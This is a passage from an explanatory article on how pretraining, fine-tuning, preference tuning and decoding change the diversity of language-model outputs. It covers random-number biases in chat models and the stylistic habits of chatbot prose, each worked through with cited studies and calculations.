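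An effective count based on embeddings is hard to interpret, so they also counted words from fixed lists. OLMo's sampled continuations mentioned 83 different countries, against 95 in the corpus. Weighted by frequency, the variety was equivalent to 42 equally common countries in the continuations and 54 in the corpus. The continuations were also less varied in the sports and occupations they mentioned. These base models seem to favour certain words more than the corpus does, though much less strongly than chatbots do.

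The way Wu and Farnia drew the fragments weakens this conclusion. They split documents at blank lines and kept paragraphs with at least 500 characters and three sentence endings. They then took a prefix and its continuation from one of these paragraphs and gave the model only the prefix. Suppose a paragraph deep inside a history of Peru begins "The new president". In the corpus, the next words depend on the whole document up to that point. A model given only those three words has to continue them as if they opened a text. Because texts open differently from the paragraphs in the middle of them, even a perfect model of the corpus would give different probabilities in the two cases.

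This could bias the result in either direction. Paragraphs from the middle of documents may continue in more varied ways, because each draws on names and subjects introduced earlier in its document. That would make the corpus look more varied than a perfect model's output. Discarding short paragraphs probably has the opposite effect, because it removes headings, lists and other odd material that the models can still produce.

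The results for other lengths fit the idea that the missing context matters. With four tokens of prefix and four of continuation, the gap for OLMo almost disappears, at 532.2 in the corpus and 529.5 under plain sampling. In a separate test with 64-token continuations, the shortfall was 6% after eight tokens of prefix and 4% after 32. But Wu and Farnia's explanation is that a longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations for a model to miss. Giving the models all the text that preceded each paragraph would help decide between the two explanations.

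Wu and Farnia's plain sampling may also not have drawn from the models' full distributions. They report setting top-p to 1.0, but Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual software for running models like these, has long kept only the 50 most probable tokens by default. If that setting stayed on, it would have removed a good deal of variety, because far more than 50 tokens are plausible after a three-token prefix. Part of the gap would then come from decoding and not from the base models.

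### How base models can be both too varied and too narrow

Cao and colleagues find that base models are too random, Wu and Farnia find that they are not varied enough, and both findings could be true of the same model.

The studies looked at different lengths of text. Errors accumulate over many tokens, but Wu and Farnia's main test stops after two. The hypothetical model that gives 0.1% of its probability to ill-formed tokens would produce at least one in 0.2% of two-token continuations, compared with 63% of 1,000-token ones. Any shortage of rare countries, by contrast, would show up immediately.

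The two studies also measured different things. Cao and colleagues' entropy depends only on the probabilities of tokens, so it rises by the same amount whether a model spreads its probability over sensible alternatives or over nonsense. Wu and Farnia's count depends on how similar the resulting texts are. A model that mentions fewer countries than its corpus but occasionally produces garble could have a higher entropy than the corpus and still cover fewer of its meanings. The models also had very different amounts of context, with at least 128 tokens of connected text in one study and usually three tokens in the other.

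LeBrun and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language shows that one model can make both errors. Their models gave too little probability to rare but real sentences, which makes output narrower, and too much to damaged ones, which makes it more random. In an experiment by Wu and Farnia, added randomness also went partly to continuations that don't belong in the corpus. They raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, so that its effective count matched that of the corpus. They estimated that 7% of the output lay outside the range of the corpus continuations, and a separate language model gave the output lower probabilities than it gave the real text.

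### What decoding adds

Developers rarely sample from a model's full distribution, because long texts would become incoherent. Instead, they lower the temperature or use top-k or top-p sampling. Cao and colleagues found that the temperature needed to bring the entropy back down to the log loss was similar for small and large models. This may be why people still cut off about as much of the distribution with large models as with small ones. These sampling rules also make the output depart from the statistics of the training text, separately from any effect of pretraining or post-training.

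Top-p sampling changes the distribution of a single token only slightly, but it can greatly change the distribution of whole texts. At a threshold of 0.95, it removes at most 5% of the probability at each step, so the total variation distance between the token distributions before and after is at most 0.05. Suppose it removes 3% at each step. The chance that 100 tokens of plain sampling would include none of the removed ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Top-p sampling cannot produce the other 95% of the texts that plain sampling would, so the distance between the two distributions over texts is at least 0.95. Many of the excluded texts differ from a permitted one by only a word or two, but these are the unusual words that top-p sampling removes.

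Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer, but not impossible. A token that is 50 times less likely than another at temperature 1 becomes 133 times less likely at 0.8.

Wu and Farnia's figures show how much the choice of decoding rule matters for a base model. Compared with plain sampling, top-p at 0.9 lowered OLMo's effective count by 10, while greedy decoding lowered it by 78, nearly twice the gap between the corpus and plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, "UK" and "United States" made up 40% of OLMo's country mentions, compared with 13% in the corpus. The model had not been fine-tuned, though someone who saw only this output might well attribute the concentration on two countries to fine-tuning.

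## How does post-training change the probabilities a base model gives?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but on example responses instead of the corpus. Developers count the loss only on the responses and use the prompts as context. As in pretraining, a model minimizes this loss by matching the text it is trained on, which is now the examples. If 90% of the example stories open with a character's name, the loss is lowest when the model gives such openings a 90% probability after a request for a story, whatever their share in the corpus. SFT is therefore designed to move a model away from the statistics of its corpus and toward those of the examples.

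Preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) make high-scoring responses more probable, rather than training the model to match a given text. The resulting probabilities depend on the scores, the model's starting probabilities, and how strongly training penalises departures from those starting probabilities.

### A small set of examples as the target

SFT datasets are small, so rare options can be absent by chance. If 1% of the available stories open with a letter, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. In that case, a model that matched the sample's frequencies exactly would never open a story with a letter.

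This might suggest that SFT on little data always makes a model repetitive, but Skobelev and colleagues showed that the error can go either way. They considered many training runs, each on a fresh sample of examples, and split the average error in the coincidence probability C into three parts:

average C(q) − C(p) = V + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x) b(x).

Here p is the distribution that the examples come from and q is the fine-tuned model's. V is the variance of q between runs, summed over the options, and b(x) is the average error in the probability of option x. V and Σ b(x)² are never negative, so they can only make outputs coincide more often than the examples do. The last term can be negative, for instance if the model starts out more varied than the examples and training stops early. All three terms shrink toward zero as q gets closer to p. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models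 on people's answers to three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models typically coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey answers did. After fine-tuning on enough examples, the ratio was close to 1 for all four.

Developers don't usually fine-tune on representative samples of human answers, though. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied ordinary instruction data and proposed two causes of lost variety. One is neglect, in which the model learns the common patterns in the examples and misses the rare ones. The other is forgetting, in which it loses options it learned in pretraining. Each training step lowers the scores of good alternatives to the token in the example. In pretraining, other documents raise those scores again, but a small fine-tuning set may contain no examples that do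 so.

They fine-tuned several models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. They then measured how many words and phrases a model's responses to the same prompt had in common, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower means more varied. These are the results on short instructions for three models with no earlier post-training:

| Training | Mistral 12B | OLMo 2 13B | Pythia 12B |
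|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| SFT with focal loss | 29.3 | 29.0 | 22.2 |
| SFT with GEM loss | 27.7 | 27.0 | 17.6 |
| SFT with TOFU loss | 21.2 | 21.3 | 16.1 |

Ordinary SFT roughly tripled or quadrupled the overlap. On story prompts, it increased the overlap by a factor of about two or more. Some of the base models' variety was probably poor writing, since the average quality ratings from a language model judge rose from 2.6–3.8 out of 5 to 3.8–4.3.

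The last three rows are the evidence for the two causes. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so it should reduce neglect. An earlier research team designed GEM to limit forgetting, and Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that it amounts to applying cross-entropy to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Their own loss, TOFU, combines the two ideas. Focal loss and GEM each reduced the overlap, and TOFU reduced it further.

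This evidence is indirect, because both losses would add variety even to a model with no neglect or forgetting. If the examples split 90/10 between two options, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match that split, but focal loss (exponent 1) is lowest at about 77/23 and GEM (temperature 0.7) at about 82/18. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that SFT involves too few updates to reach GEM's optimum, so this flattening may not account for the whole improvement. A more direct test would be to check which responses disappear. They should be ones that are rare in Alpaca if the cause is neglect, or ones that the base model used to give and Alpaca lacks if the cause is forgetting.

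### Rewards with a penalty for change

RLHF aims for a high average score R(y) over the model's responses y, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p(y) is the starting model's probability for a whole response and π(y) is the new model's, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β D(π‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

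J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (p(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

Only the KL divergence depends on π, so the best possible model is π*, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains towards the same optimum, using a reward inferred from the judgements. The starting model has usually already been through SFT, so p may differ from the base model's probabilities.

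Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β].

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the responses keep their starting proportions, whatever the value of β. For example, suppose a model solves a maths problem by one valid method 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 92%. RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.1, the weight of each correct method grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the optimum is 75% for the first method, 25% for the second and 0.05% for wrong answers. The total variation distance (TV) from the starting model is 0.92, but the ratio between the two methods is still 3 to 1.

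### When raters prefer familiar text

If preference tuning only removed bad responses, the good ones would stay in proportion, and a chatbot's jokes would be as varied as the base model's better jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this fails because raters favour text that is typical. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. They model the reward as

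R(y) = u(y) + α log p(y),

where u(y) is how useful the response really is, p(y) is the base model's probability, which serves as a measure of typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp[α log p(y)/β] equals p(y) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Equally useful responses no longer keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Two equally good jokes with a 60/40 split in the base model then have weights of 0.6⁶ = 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ = 0.0041, a split of about 92/8. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 1/6 would have the same effect if the temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. But post-training sharpens the model's own probabilities, so the effect remains when the user samples at temperature 1.

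To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response to which a base model gave a higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They fitted a standard model of choice, in which the log odds of preferring one response equal the difference in reward. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

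They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of these datasets, so the bias may not be limited to human raters. These checks did not adjust for correctness.

The evidence for some bias seems strong, but the bias's size in the formula is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If two responses are each 100 tokens long, the difference between their totals is 100 times the difference between their averages, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole response. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then only 1.06, and a 60/40 split becomes about 61/39. With β = 0.001, the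 exponent is 6.7, and the split becomes 94/6. So for long responses, typicality bias of the measured strength causes severe mode collapse only if the penalty is weak.

Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity or completeness. If raters preferred the more probable response because it was clearer, α would partly measure usefulness, and the sharpening among equally clear responses would be weaker than the estimate implies.

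### When the optimum itself is concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* whether a perfectly trained model would be diverse under common settings, meaning that it would give every high-reward response a high probability. They found two conditions under which it usually wouldn't.

One is a weak penalty combined with varied rewards. They describe a penalty weight of β = 0.001 as common. At that weight, if two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other, a factor with 44 digits. Reward models produce continuous scores, so two good stories are unlikely to tie exactly, and even a meaningless difference in their scores could nearly eliminate one of them.

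The other condition is equal rewards with very unequal starting probabilities, and here the strength of the penalty doesn't matter. If one correct answer starts out 1,000 times as probable as another, it stays 1,000 times as probable. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want the model to cover all good answers. But a model that keeps these proportions has departed from its starting probabilities only by dropping wrong answers, so if the base model matched its corpus, the concentration on one answer came from the corpus.

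When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β decides which matters more. Two responses end up equally probable if

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β log [p(y₁)/p(y₂)].

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-reward response started out 6.7 times as probable. According to the formula, the two are equally probable after training when β = 0.132. In the simulation, the lower-reward response was still more probable at β = 0.15, but the higher-reward response was more probable at β = 0.10. Post-training can therefore concentrate probability on a response that was uncommon in the base model.

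*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because it defines collapse differently. Any response that has some probability at the start still has some at the optimum, because exp(R/β) is never zero. This guarantee is too weak to matter to a user, who will never see a response whose probability has fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

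GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. At the optimum, 1 and 2 would keep their starting proportions. But across a range of penalties, all but one of the runs with this reward ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried changing the reward of each good response to cancel out its starting probability, which makes all good responses equally probable at the optimum. With this change, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

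### Training without the penalty

The ordinary runs lost more variety than the optimum requires, so the formula for π* can't fully explain the loss. Some of the extra loss probably comes from the path that training takes, an effect that is easiest to see when there is no penalty.

With β = 0, the objective is just the average reward. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimum gives it all the probability, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability between them is optimal. Even a tiny penalty would preserve their starting proportions at the optimum, but without one the objective doesn't depend on those proportions.

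They still affect the outcome, because training begins from them. Return to the maths problem with two correct methods at 6% and 2%, and suppose the model has one adjustable score for each method and one for all wrong answers together. Following the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate

π(y) × [R(y) − average reward].

Both correct methods have a reward of 1 throughout, but the first starts out three times as likely as the second, so its score initially rises three times as fast. This widens the gap in probability, which widens the gap in speed. By the time wrong answers are down to 1%, the first method is about 65 times as likely as the second. Training on a limited number of sampled responses adds chance, since a method that stops appearing in the samples gets no further reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also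 attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective, and argues that poor exploration and weak penalties don't fully explain it.

A small KL penalty may not do much to preserve variety if the network can't represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 and 1 and compares models that a real network could reach. Suppose one such model gives varied answers, is 99% correct, and has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the starting model. Another gives almost the same answer every time, is 99.9% correct, and has a divergence of 5 nats. If β is the weight of the penalty, the objective is 0.99 − 2β for the first and 0.999 − 5β for the second. The repetitive model therefore scores higher whenever β is below 0.003, although it is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate.

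The penalty used in actual training runs may also differ from the one in the derivation. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that several widely used open-source programs may compute the penalty's gradient incorrectly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some methods may in effect have penalised D(p‖π) instead of D(π‖p). The optimum is then βp(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards keep their starting proportions in that case too.

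### Departures that need both stages

The starting probability p(y) is a factor in both of these optima. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. An error in the prior carries over into the result, and typicality bias enlarges the error.

Suppose two equally good answers are split 50/50 in the corpus, but the base model has learned 60/40. If post-training raises each probability to the power of 6 and rescales them to sum to 1, the split becomes 92/8. The total variation distance is 0.10 from corpus to base model and 0.32 from base model to post-trained model. Post-training therefore accounts for most of the distance, which is consistent with the weak form of the argument. But the 92/8 split also depends on the base model's error. If the base model had matched the corpus, the same post-training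 would have left the split at 50/50, because raising two equal probabilities to the same power keeps them equal.

But if the corpus itself is split 60/40, the base model has made no error and the whole departure comes from post-training. In both cases the split changes from 60/40 in the base model to 92/8 in the chatbot, so you need to check the corpus to tell the two cases apart.

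## Why do chat models keep picking the same "random" number?

Researchers usually don't know what a chatbot's training corpus contains, so they can't tell whether its habits come from that text. Requests for random choices avoid some of this difficulty because the prompt specifies the right distribution. If a user asks for a uniform random number between 1 and 100, each number should come up 1% of the time. Quality can't explain why a model favours one number, since 42 is no better an answer than 61. The answers are also short enough for researchers to compute the probability of every one. These tests are well suited to finding the stage of training at which a model's answers become concentrated, though they don't show directly whether the model matches its corpus.

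### A cause that nobody had checked

In 2022, a pseudonymous researcher compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Across similar prompts, text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number about 10% to 70% of the probability. It favoured particular results even when the prompt said the number came from a fair die. But its distribution became much flatter when the prompt imitated a Python session that was about to print a random number.

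The researcher blamed RLHF, and many people repeated this explanation for months before it emerged that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The company's documentation described supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The researcher also probably compared the model with the wrong base model, davinci. The right one was probably code-davinci-002, but it gave similar random numbers to davinci.

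OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. When other researchers repeated the test, this model did not collapse onto 97. Across the four prompts they tried, base models did not consistently have higher entropy than post-trained ones.

The original comparison showed that the two models behaved differently, but it could not show which kind of training was responsible, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the models had been trained. The follow-up doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause either, since it covered one RLHF model and a few prompts. And most of the highly rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 came from earlier post-trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning could have reproduced a pattern that RLHF created.

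### Several chat models from one base

Open models allow better comparisons because their developers release the base model and describe the later training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four versions post-trained from it. One was Meta's chat model. The other three were trained with an open recipe called Tulu 3, one through SFT, one through DPO, and one through the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

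Each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random integer between 0 and 10. On a chi-squared measure of how uneven the counts were, the post-trained models' answers were at least about ten times as far from uniform as the base models'. Among the post-trained versions, the one with only SFT was the closest to uniform and Meta's chat model was the furthest. The larger models' answers were less uniform than the smaller models', even among the base models. The base models' most common answer was already 7, but by a much smaller margin than after post-training.

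When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the three large Tulu models used the eleven available numbers more evenly overall than the large base model did, partly by avoiding repeats. In ten random draws from eleven numbers, three repeats is the most common outcome, and a sequence with no repeats occurs only about once in 650. Three repeats was also the most common outcome for the base models, but for every post-trained model the most common outcome was zero.

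West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities. The program always searched the model's most probable hiding place, so how often it found the model shows how strongly the model favoured one place.

| Player | Found, 8B model | Found, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base model | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tulu, SFT | 59.1% | 46.9% |
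| Tulu, DPO | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu, full recipe | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Meta's chat model | 56.5% | 69.0% |

The base models were predictable too, but less so. In rock paper scissors against a similar opponent, where a random player would break even, the 70B base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 to 50 points for the post-trained versions.

A small poetry contest gave a similar result. People compared short poems on four subjects by the 70B base model and two post-trained versions. On all four subjects, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but never the one judged most pleasant. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on judgements like these would probably do little to encourage unpredictability.

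Because all these models started from the same base, differences in the pretraining corpus can't explain the results. But each model received prompts in its own usual format, which could explain some of the gap. Ansari controlled for format more tightly by fixing the point at which the number had to appear. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, from five developers, post-training moved the distribution further from uniform. For numbers between 1 and 30, the total variation distance (TV) from uniform rose from 0.063 to 0.520 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. The highest possible value is 0.967, and the post-trained Gemma model answered 17 almost every time.

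The favourite number usually changed as well. If post-training only sharpened the base model's preferences, as typicality bias would do, the favourite would stay the same, but it did so in only 3 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 99% and almost never chose 17. When choosing between 1 and 100, post-trained models also almost never picked multiples of 10, whereas base models picked them at 0.92 times the uniform rate. Sharpening alone looks like an incomplete explanation, although the prompts differed in format and a base model might have had another favourite if it had seen the chat prompt.

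### Changing one thing at a time

Jang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about where the concentration arises. GPT-4o's preference for 42 was one of many. The model answered "heads" for 85% of coin flips and G for 47% of random letters. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. The strength of the preference varied widely among other chat models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers.

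Jang and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o was asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. A user would need a temperature of about 17 to get a 70/30 split, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2. When the prompt didn't state a split, A was only about 665 times as probable as B, so asking for 70/30 made the probabilities more lopsided, perhaps because the model treated the larger share as a sign of the right answer.

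GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so they used open models to look for the source. They collected 200 answers for each of five target distributions, measured the total variation distance (TV) between the requested and actual distributions, and averaged the results. The targets were a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options.

In the comparison of three model families, Mistral 7B's average TV rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. RLHF therefore isn't necessary for the effect, as results for text-davinci-002 had already suggested.

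The Allen Institute for AI released a version of OLMo 2 from each training stage, which allowed a finer comparison. The average TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each contributed a little over 40% of the total increase and RLVR about 15%, so the increase didn't all come from one late stage. These figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do on its own, because each stage started from the model the previous one produced.

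A long period of further training does not by itself make a model a worse sampler. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens that were not instruction data. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the chat model built from the same base scored 0.540. The content or objective of the further training must therefore matter.

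Post-training doesn't have to narrow a model's answers either. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) introduces a post-training method meant to preserve a range of answers. On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in that training, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

Jang and colleagues' comparisons still had a weakness, because the base and chat models received different prompts. Base models often ignore bare instructions, so their prompts included three worked examples, while the chat models' prompts had none. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues gave the same prompts, with the same three examples, to a series of models. They made these models by subtracting the base model's weights from the post-trained model's and adding a fraction of the result back to the base model. A fraction of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives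 the post-trained model, and 1.25 goes beyond it in the same direction.

| Fraction of the update | OLMo 2, base to SFT (TV) | Qwen2.5, base to chat (TV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Only the weights change within each column, so neither the prompt nor the decoder can explain the rise. With its usual chat prompt, the Qwen model scored 0.540 instead of 0.459, so the prompt format accounts for roughly a quarter of its original gap. The prompt format made almost no difference for OLMo.

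The two models go wrong in different ways. A model that followed every request exactly would give its top answer a probability of 0.46, averaged over the five targets. Qwen's average rose from 0.59 to 0.85 as the fraction went from 0 to 1, leaving it far too concentrated. OLMo's rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, which is about right on average, so its SFT version must either favour the wrong options or be too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others. A higher TV therefore doesn't always mean that a model has collapsed onto one answer.

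These experiments establish that the post-training update causes much of the failure in these two models, but not which part of the training data or objective is responsible. Jang and colleagues point to the reward. A rater or reward model usually scores one response at a time, so a model that always answers 42 gets the same score as one that answers 42 in 1% of cases. Chance differences during training can then grow, as they did when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers together, so that training could reward the right mixture, but they did not test this.

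SFT needs a different explanation because it does reward matching the frequencies in its examples. If those examples contain only a few requests for a random number, the model may learn those particular answers. It may also learn to put most of its probability on one answer, since most questions in an instruction dataset have a best answer, and it could then do the same for questions that don't.

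### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

To test whether chat models fail because they don't understand the requests, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same five targets in ten ways. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call. Some of these mentioned the model's bias, included 20 examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average TV stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities, and the average TV was 0.03.

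GPT-4o apparently succeeded with lists by writing out an arrangement with the right proportions, a task that has a good answer and needs no randomness. Its success therefore doesn't mean that it can sample when it has more room. Ten separate lists for the same target put their items in almost exactly the same order, which would not happen with independent draws. For the fair coin, the model alternated between heads and tails. When the prompt asked for a "list" of just one item, the model failed as badly as before.

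One of the step-by-step prompts told GPT-4o to pick a random number u between 0 and 1, then convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any u below 0.7 means A. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its values of u ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. The model could apply the rule but lacked a source of randomness for picking u. On two of the other targets, though, its answer usually didn't match u.

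A language model doesn't need an internal source of randomness, because the decoder samples each token at random. The model only has to give the tokens suitable probabilities. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B could describe the five targets by writing lists, with an average TV of about 0.08 for the base version and 0.06 for the chat version. But for single draws, the chat version was much worse than the base (0.34 against 0.19). In this model, then, post-training damaged the probabilities of individual answers but left the knowledge of the distribution intact.

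The same gap appears with real opinions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and had it answer 100 survey questions as each of them. The average total variation distance between its answers and the real survey results was 0.46. When they asked the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly, the distance fell to 0.22. GPT-4o therefore estimated how opinions vary more accurately than it reproduced that variation by simulating respondents.

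### How good were the base models?

Calling this a loss of ability suggests that base models could do the task. On Jang and colleagues' five targets, a perfect sampler would score about 0.04, because 200 draws never match a distribution exactly. A program that ignored the request and chose evenly among the options would score about 0.20, and one that always gave the most probable option would score 0.54.

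The three base models scored 0.19 to 0.20, so on average they did no better than the program that ignored the request. The request did affect their answers, since the Mistral and Qwen base models came within 0.08 of the 70/30 target. But all three failed on the two uneven five-way targets, with TVs between 0.30 and 0.37. Choosing evenly among the five options would score 0.40 on one and 0.30 on the other. The post-trained Qwen model scored 0.54, which is exactly the score for always giving the most probable option.

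*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on a wider range of problems. It tested models on 448 tasks based on known distributions, some stated outright and others implied by a program or a story. A model failed a task if its 100 answers would be extremely unlikely under the true distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. Three small base models, tested only on the text and code problems, passed between 11% and 18%.

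Post-training therefore worsened an existing weakness in most of Jang and colleagues' models, which supports the weak form of the fine-tuning argument for this task. The base models' errors don't show whether the strong form is true, because a model can fail to do what a prompt asks and still match the statistics of its training text.

### People have favourite numbers too

A uniform distribution is also a poor guide to the numbers in the corpus. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports that the numbers chatbots pick most often vary with the model and the language of the prompt, and attributes these choices to human biases in the training data. The variation between languages fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out post-training, because post-training examples are also written in particular languages.

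Human bias could explain why 7 is popular. It was the most common choice for 11 of the 16 base models that Ansari tested on numbers from 1 to 10, and for most of the post-trained ones. In the surveys, 28.4% of people chose 7, compared with the 10% expected if they chose evenly among ten numbers, so their choices are at least 0.18 from uniform in TV. The median for the base models was 0.19, which is about what imitating people might produce. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys mostly covered digits from 0 to 9 and the full human distribution could be further from uniform. The training text must also contain program-generated random numbers, which would pull a model that reproduced its statistics back towards uniform.

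The human bias found in the surveys is too small to explain the median of 0.74 for post-trained models. GPT-4o picked 7 in 97% of its answers. That distribution is at least 0.87 from uniform and at least 0.69 from the survey results, so it is far from both, whichever is closer to the corpus.

However, a chatbot's human-like biases do not all come from pretraining. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) summarises more than a century of research showing that people who try to invent random sequences switch between outcomes too often and avoid long runs. In West and Potts' number sequences, only the post-trained models avoided repeats in much the same way. The base models repeated numbers about as often as a real random process, which they may have learned from program output, since long lists of random numbers on the web often come from software.

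## Why does chatbot prose overuse certain words and constructions?

Unlike a request for a random number, a request for an essay doesn't specify the right distribution of outputs, so researchers who study chatbot prose usually compare it with human writing. That comparison alone can't separate the effects of the training text, pretraining and post-training. The most useful studies therefore compare both a base model and its post-trained version with the same human texts.

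### Matched continuations

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and speech transcripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

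"Do LLMs write like humans?" compares human and model text on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from a scheme by the linguist Douglas Biber. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. This sentence from GPT-4o has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." These models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations as humans did. Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". GPT-4o used about half as many passives with no stated agent as humans did. On all three features, the Llama base models were closer to the human rate.

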